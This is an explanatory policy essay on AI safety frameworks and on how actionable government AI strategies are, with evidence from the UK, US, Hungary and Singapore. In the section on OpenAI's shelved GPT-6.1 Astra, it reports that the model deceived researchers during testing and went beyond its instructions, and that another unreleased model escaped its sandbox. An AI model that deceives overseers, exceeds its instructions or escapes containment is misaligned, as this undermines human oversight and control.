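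Companies have a practical reason to keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the frameworks they publish to comply with AI laws. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own way, and some of their rules depend on how much computing power a developer used, so a single document would have to switch between definitions. But the separation may leave a company's most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which is harder for regulators to enforce. A court might have to decide whether SB 53 covers that policy when the company has published a separate framework for compliance.

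Rules about what a framework must contain can prevent some of this. SB 53 lists subjects that developers have to cover, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, so a company cannot leave out a difficult one. However, the law requires companies to describe their approach to each subject without setting a minimum standard. A developer can cover every subject and still describe its safeguards as loosely as many of the twelve companies did.

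The EU Code goes further by calling for companies to define measurable levels of risk and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company that described its limit only as "severe" harm would struggle to meet the first requirement. Companies still propose the levels, so how strict the levels are depends largely on whether the AI Office rejects weak ones.

SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses one of SaferAI's complaints, that outsiders often cannot tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. The month before, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. If the law had applied and covered the draft, xAI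 could still have dropped the thresholds, but doing so without explanation might have been harder.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to the model launched earlier in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers during testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

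This is good evidence that a company's own standards can stop a product, even in a highly competitive market, but it does not look like an if-then commitment at work. The High and Critical levels concern what a model can do, such as attack well-protected computer systems, while Jain's explanation was about how the model behaved. OpenAI seems to have judged that the model was not good enough, without pointing to a published threshold that required it to stop.

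OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses that let an AI system work unsupervised do not want it to mislead them or exceed its instructions. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it was giving up an improvement rather than its only advanced product. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and trusted but that could help a few of them do great harm.

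An unpublished standard also gives outsiders little to check. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but readers cannot tell from this how much deception the company would tolerate or whether it will apply the same limit to its next model. If OpenAI had published a test and a maximum score, it could still have shelved the model, and anyone could have compared later models with the same limit.

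OpenAI had taken a broader step in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. It did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to eWeek, the company had not said at the time when its largest training run would resume. Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI did slow down, but the accident seems to have influenced it more than any promise did.

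OpenAI now argues, as Anthropic does, that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes proposed thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building a more capable model. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how a company would pass.

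## Which features make a strategy actionable, and how such strategies have fared

A government strategy is actionable only if officials can tell from the text who should do what, and outsiders can check later whether they did it. Seven features may help: a single owner, a deadline, assigned funding, a measure with a baseline, legal force, outside reporting and a consequence for failure.

Several plans with some of these features are now old enough to check. One is the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which responds to 50 recommendations the government commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford.

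### How each feature works and how it can fail

An owner is the office or official answerable for a commitment. Naming one gives a minister someone to call when work stalls, and stops each department from assuming that another is doing the job. Brazil's 2021 AI strategy has about 50 actions, but Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the government had not initially assigned them to particular bodies. Even a named owner can fail if it lacks authority over other departments or if a reorganisation abolishes the post.

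A deadline makes delay visible and gives officials a reason to prioritise a task over undated work, but it achieves little if the task is trivial. Clifford wanted Britain to reform its rules on text and data mining, the copying of many works so that software can analyse them. The government responded that it had launched a consultation, and listed the delivery date as the end of 2024, which was two weeks before it published the response.

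Departments cannot hire staff or sign contracts until someone has assigned the money. Clifford asked for a long-term computing plan "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". The government agreed but promised only a 10-year roadmap. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, complained that the plan lacked detail on funding. The government still committed £2 billion to computing later. A funding figure can also be misleading if it covers a programme so broad that nobody can tell how much reaches the promised work.

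A measurable target lets people judge progress before the deadline only if they know the starting point. Britain promised to expand its AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The UK government puts capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025 (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second). A twentyfold increase from the 2024 level would be 40 exaFLOPs, and Britain would have been about halfway there within a year. The government instead set the target at 420 exaFLOPs, twenty times the 2025 level, which requires growth of about 82% a year.

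Many indicators in AI strategies measure a country's AI activity more than the effects of its policy. Pelissari and colleagues examined 12 countries' strategies and found that five relied systematically on indicators. Common ones included the number of AI researchers, patents and companies using AI, which can all rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the strategy. Argentina's strategy listed more than 70 indicators without naming a source for the data.

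Legal force makes it unlawful to ignore a duty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores national policies out of 5 for legal force. A strategy with no legal obligations gets 1, voluntary guidance 2, a binding executive order 4 and a comprehensive statute 5. The one-point gap between the last two understates how much easier it is to undo an order than a statute.

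Outside reporting lets someone who gains nothing from a good result judge the government's work. It is less useful if that person sees only what the government chooses to publish, or if nobody has to respond to the findings.

Penalties for failure give officials a reason to care about the report. Some of the best evidence comes from England, where the government began rating hospitals in 2001, partly on waiting times, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt this policy, and found that the policy had reduced long waits. But penalties can also lead officials to promise less, as the incentives of American agencies suggest.

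### One vague promise rewritten step by step

Clifford recommended that the British government quickly identify at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers. The government agreed, then wrote that its science and technology department would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". It gave the same answer to five other recommendations about data. The only deadline it set was to publish "further details" by summer 2025.

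Prabhakar and colleagues grade implementation plans from 1 to 5. The table rewrites the promise at each level and then adds the features they score separately. All its dates and amounts are invented.

| Level | Wording | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public data is a national asset. | Nothing to carry out |
| 2 | The government will explore how to open public data to AI researchers. | An intention |
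| 3 | The government will choose five datasets, remove personal details and release them. | Steps and a quantity |
| 4 | The science department will choose five datasets in 2027 and release them in 2028. | An owner and rough dates |
| 5 | The science department will choose five datasets by March 31, 2027. The department holding each one will release it by June 30, 2028. They will pay for this from £10 million in the 2027 budget. | Exact dates, divided duties and money |
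| Measure added | At least 200 research teams will use the data in 2030, up from 40 in 2026. | A result with a baseline |
| Outside reporting added | The National Audit Office will publish a progress report every December. | An independent judge |
| Consequence added | If a dataset is late, the minister must explain why to Parliament within 30 days. | A cost for failure |
| Legal force added | An act of Parliament imposes these duties. | A duty that only Parliament can remove |

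The biggest improvement for an outsider comes between levels 2 and 4, where the promise becomes possible to break. Level 5 helps the officials who do the work, because they know what they can spend. But a department could fully satisfy level 5 by releasing five datasets that nobody wants, and only the measure of use would reveal the problem.

The scale also combines features that can occur separately. A plan with exact dates or owners, but not both, would probably get a 3. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet had several people score complete sets of national policies, so nobody knows how often scorers would agree. They also stress that a high score does not show that anyone carried out the policy.

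A government may still act when its strategy scores low. The British government assigned more than £100 million to its National Data Library, issued guidelines on preparing data for AI, and asked researchers and companies which data they wanted, although its promise to "explore" required none of these steps.

### Britain's 50 recommendations after a year

The government's answers to Clifford's first 22 recommendations, on computing, data and skills, all include a delivery date, usually given as a season. Most also name a department. A new AI Opportunities Unit reports to the technology secretary on progress. The plan is much stronger on owners and dates than Canada's 2026 strategy.

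However, several of the dates are only for publishing documents. The government answered five of the six computing recommendations by promising to set out its approach in a single computing strategy, and four of those answers promised nothing more. The six answers on data promised only further details. Two publications could therefore fulfil the promises in ten of the first 22 answers, as worded.

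In its progress report, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government said that by its own assessment it had met 38 of the 50 actions, or 76%. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, the prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard that tracks the plan.

In her foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the government had met 38 actions. The introduction more carefully describes this as meeting "our commitments against" them. The difference matters where the government had promised less than Clifford asked for, because keeping the weaker promise would not fulfil his recommendation. For example, he wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation, but it agreed only to have departments "request" reports from regulators with significant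 AI activities.

Progress was uneven. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calculated that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In 2025 the government had also said that it would consult on a law for the most powerful AI models and that it intended to put its AI safety institute on a statutory footing. When it reported on safety and regulation a year later, it listed £240 million for the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, but mentioned neither the law nor the statutory footing. The money lets the institute hire staff and test models, but a statute would also have made it harder for a later government to close the institute.

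The technology industry association techUK supports the plan, so its reservations carry some weight. Its *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) notes good progress on computing plans, skills programmes and new institutions. But many of the actions closest to everyday use, such as expanding pilots nationally and helping small firms adopt AI, were still under way.

AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with power and planning permission, show the gap between making a decision and carrying it out. By January 2026 the government had designated five and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but it still listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work to do. Designating a zone is a real decision, though it provides no capacity for training models until someone builds a data centre there.

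The 50 actions on Clifford's list will gradually cover less of what the government is doing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another "major package", which a count based on that list may not include.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave named officials more than 100 tasks, many with deadlines. The director of the National Science Foundation, for example, had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The order was legally binding on agencies, but it could not provide new money.

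In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, had checked the earliest tasks after 90 days. Its researchers marked a task as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet. The research pilot met this standard because it had a website and its partners had announced it. The researchers could not verify some other tasks, including ones on AI in transportation. Officials may have carried those out internally, but the public had no evidence beyond the government's own statements.

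President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The short deadlines helped because agencies had already finished many one-off tasks by then. The research pilot survived. By August 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Biden's order also led to 2024 rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which still applied to scientists with federal funding.

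Continuing duties fared worse. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and that requirement lapsed. Agencies also no longer had to meet hiring plans that ran beyond the revocation. A new government can take over a programme that has users and partners, whereas a reporting duty can end without anyone having to close it down.

### Owners and dates in the 2023 cybersecurity plan

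The United States published a national cybersecurity strategy in March 2023 and an implementation plan that July. The plan gave each of its 69 initiatives a responsible agency and a quarter and year for completion. Eighteen agencies led at least one initiative. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, had until the end of 2024 to update the national plan for responding to cyberattacks. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director coordinated the work.

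In May 2024 the White House reported that agencies had completed 33 of the 36 initiatives due by then, or 92%. It also published a second version of the plan, with 100 initiatives. It probably helped that the plan listed agencies with their deadlines, so a missed date could be traced to the agency responsible.

GAO had reviewed the strategy and the first plan in February 2024. It judged that together they fully met four of its six standards and partly met the other two. The main gaps were in measuring results and estimating costs. GAO had found the same two weaknesses in the Defense Department's AI strategies.

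Staff at the cyber director's office replied that cybersecurity did not yet have good measures of results. They had a point, because nobody can count the attacks that a better defence prevented. But the government could measure some results at least roughly. An initiative against ransomware gangs, who lock up victims' data and demand payment, might count as complete once agencies have carried out the planned operations, but the government could also estimate whether ransom payments fell, which would matter more to victims.

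### America's AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's replacement for Biden's approach, names lead agencies for many of its recommendations but sets almost no deadlines and has no budget of its own. The Wilson Center, a research organisation in Washington, counted 103 recommendations in the plan and checked the public record for each one up to August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
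|---|---|---|
| Completed public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center approves of the plan's general approach and calls the progress significant, so hostility to the plan is unlikely to explain why it counted only seven items as completed. Even those seven are administrative outputs, such as guidance or a new programme. The 33 unverifiable recommendations may include secret work on national security.

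The administration did best where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where it needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. A new programme to export American AI systems had attracted 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winning packages. Officials had chosen sites for data centres on federal land, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centres or delivered electricity that it could credit to the plan.

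Agencies did a great deal of work without deadlines, so deadlines are not necessary for activity. But Trump also signed separate executive orders on exports and data centre permits, two of the areas with visible progress. Those orders gave agencies instructions that the plan itself could not.

Some of the progress also began before the plan. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months earlier. The Wilson Center also counts the research resource, which began under Biden's order, as substantial progress on computing access. When a plan includes existing work, readers can easily mistake progress on that work for a result of the plan.

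### Hungary's exact dates and Singapore's steadier leadership

Hungary's 2020 AI strategy had 71 goals, many due on a specific day. In *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, Ferenczy (2025) chose 22 of the most specific and measurable goals and checked their status in February 2025. Ferenczy, then a student in Budapest, relied on public documents and conversations with two people close to the strategy. The table gives some of the results.

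| Promise | Deadline | What Ferenczy found |
|---|---|---|
| Publish funding for AI start-up support | July 2021 | Published six months early, but no evidence of how well the two centres helped firms |
| Provide a supercomputer of 5 petaflops | March 2022 | Running by the end of 2022 |
| Open 100 public datasets | January 2022 | 2,283 available in 2025 |
| Train 100,000 people in AI | Start by November 2020 | Started early, but no published total |
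| Get two test sites accredited as European facilities | March 2021 | The relevant EU scheme began in 2023, without either site |
| Equip main roads for self-driving cars | 2025 | Pilots only, and no definition of the equipment |

Exact dates did not prevent the government from delivering, and it beat at least one of them. But a date could not make up for a badly designed goal. Officials had promised accreditation two years before the EU launched its testing scheme. They could neither meet nor miss the deadline for equipping the roads until they had decided what the equipment was. Several other deadlines required only a draft plan or project proposal.

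After the government let the domain for the training programme's website lapse in 2024, a gambling company bought it and kept the site's old design and logos.

Funding was just as hard to trace. Ferenczy found public funding for half of the 22 goals, about €4.65 billion in total, but three goals accounted for more than 95% of it. The largest amounts were €2.56 billion for electricity grids and €1.8 billion for digital public services. Little of that money was specifically for AI, so the total greatly overstates Hungary's AI spending.

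In 2022, the government also renamed the ministry responsible for the strategy and abolished it within months, after the minister, László Palkovics, resigned. Other ministries divided up the work until Palkovics returned as AI commissioner in 2025. Tibor Gulyás, an adviser to Palkovics, told Ferenczy that the split had not weakened the work and that the energy crisis and the war in Ukraine had drawn attention away from AI. Roland Jakab, president of the coalition that helped write the strategy, instead blamed the lack of a body with both a clear mandate and enough authority. Gulyás had helped run the policy, so he had more reason to defend it. The government had also published none of the reviews it was supposed to conduct every two years.

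Singapore kept its leadership steadier. Its AI office began under the prime minister, and Josephine Teo remained the minister responsible for AI through several reorganisations. In its 2019 strategy, the government divided each of five national projects into stages for 2022, 2025 and 2030. For example, an early stage of the healthcare project was software to spot disease in eye scans, and the last was tools to help patients manage chronic illness themselves. The government published a second strategy in 2023.

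Most actions in that second strategy have no deadlines, which weakens any simple argument for setting them. Even in the 2019 strategy, Ferenczy considers many goals harder to measure than Hungary's. Yet Singapore ranked third in the Tortoise Global AI Index in 2023, and Hungary 38th. Singapore also has almost four times Hungary's income per person and began its national computerisation plans in 1980. These advantages probably explain its ranking better than the wording of either strategy does. Ferenczy did not check whether Singapore completed its goals, so the comparison cannot show that its plans worked better.

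### Comparing the records

| Plan | Owners and dates | Money | Who judged it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI plan, 2025 | Departments; mostly seasons | Much of it decided later | The government | 38 of 50 actions met |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Named officials; days | None of its own | The White House, with some checks by Stanford HAI | All first-year tasks reported complete |
| US cybersecurity plan, 2023 | One lead agency each; quarters | No cost estimates | The White House; GAO judged the text | 33 of 36 initiatives complete |
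| America's AI Action Plan, 2025 | Many lead agencies; almost no dates | None of its own | Wilson Center | 7 of 103 recommendations complete |
| Hungary's AI strategy, 2020 | One ministry, later abolished; exact days | Found for half of the goals checked | Ferenczy | Mixed |

Governments reported the three highest completion rates themselves, while outsiders judged the other two plans, so the rates are weaker evidence for assigning owners and dates than they first appear. The Wilson Center might have accepted far fewer than 38 British actions as complete, and the White House would probably have claimed more than seven successes for its own plan. Hungary's strategy is the only one in the table that has exact dates and was judged entirely by an outsider. Its results were mixed, and the assessment covered only 22 of its 71 goals.

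A government can also raise its completion rate by listing easier tasks, without becoming more competent. Suppose it completes 95% of easy tasks, such as publishing guidance, and 40% of hard ones, such as building a power line. If it lists 30 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, it will complete 73% of them on average. If it lists 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, it will complete 51%. Officials who know that the public will see the completion rate have a reason to list more easy tasks.

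Capable governments may also write better plans. A ministry needs skilled staff and a good knowledge of its budget to set a realistic date, and the same staff will help it meet that date. Owners and deadlines in a plan may therefore be a result of effective government rather than a cause of it. Singapore's government is capable and has done well with few deadlines.

Five plans from three countries cannot settle the matter, especially because they differ in several features at once. A better test would compare similar tasks within one government, some with a named owner and date and some without, with outsiders judging them all by the same rule. The British dashboard could support part of such a study if researchers rechecked its entries. So far, the evidence best supports the narrower claim that owners, dates and measures make failure easier to detect, which is useful even if they do little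 to prevent it.

### Completed tasks, gamed targets and real results

In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, criticises the British government for tracking money, programmes and reports on its dashboards but not whether AI is changing the country's economic growth. Li is right that completing all 50 actions would not by itself show that Britain was better off. However, one year is too short to see much effect on growth, and officials have to launch a programme before anyone can benefit from it.

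Some evidence falls between showing that a government completed a task and showing that the country became richer. The UK government reported that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service. This is stronger evidence than the creation of a fund for such tools, because it shows that hospitals use them. The next step would be to compare how quickly and accurately doctors diagnose patients with and without the tools. The government said the tools were improving care, but its progress report included no such comparison.

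The skills programme shows how a measure of progress can differ from the goal. Britain wants to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, but it reported its progress in courses delivered, which number more than one million. One worker may take five courses, or finish one and learn little. If officials treated courses as the target, they could reach 10 million by offering very short ones.

Officials have gamed targets in this way before. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines targets for English health services. Ambulances were supposed to reach the most urgent patients within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their times to meet the limit. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, so some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting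 the target. Reported performance improved considerably, but Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

AI plans are easier to game than targets measured in minutes or hours, because terms such as "adoption", and even "AI", have less settled definitions. Governments can make gaming harder by fixing definitions before the work starts and having outsiders check a random sample of the claims. They can also pair each count with a measure that wouldn't change if the count were gamed, such as how many trained workers still use AI in their jobs a year later.
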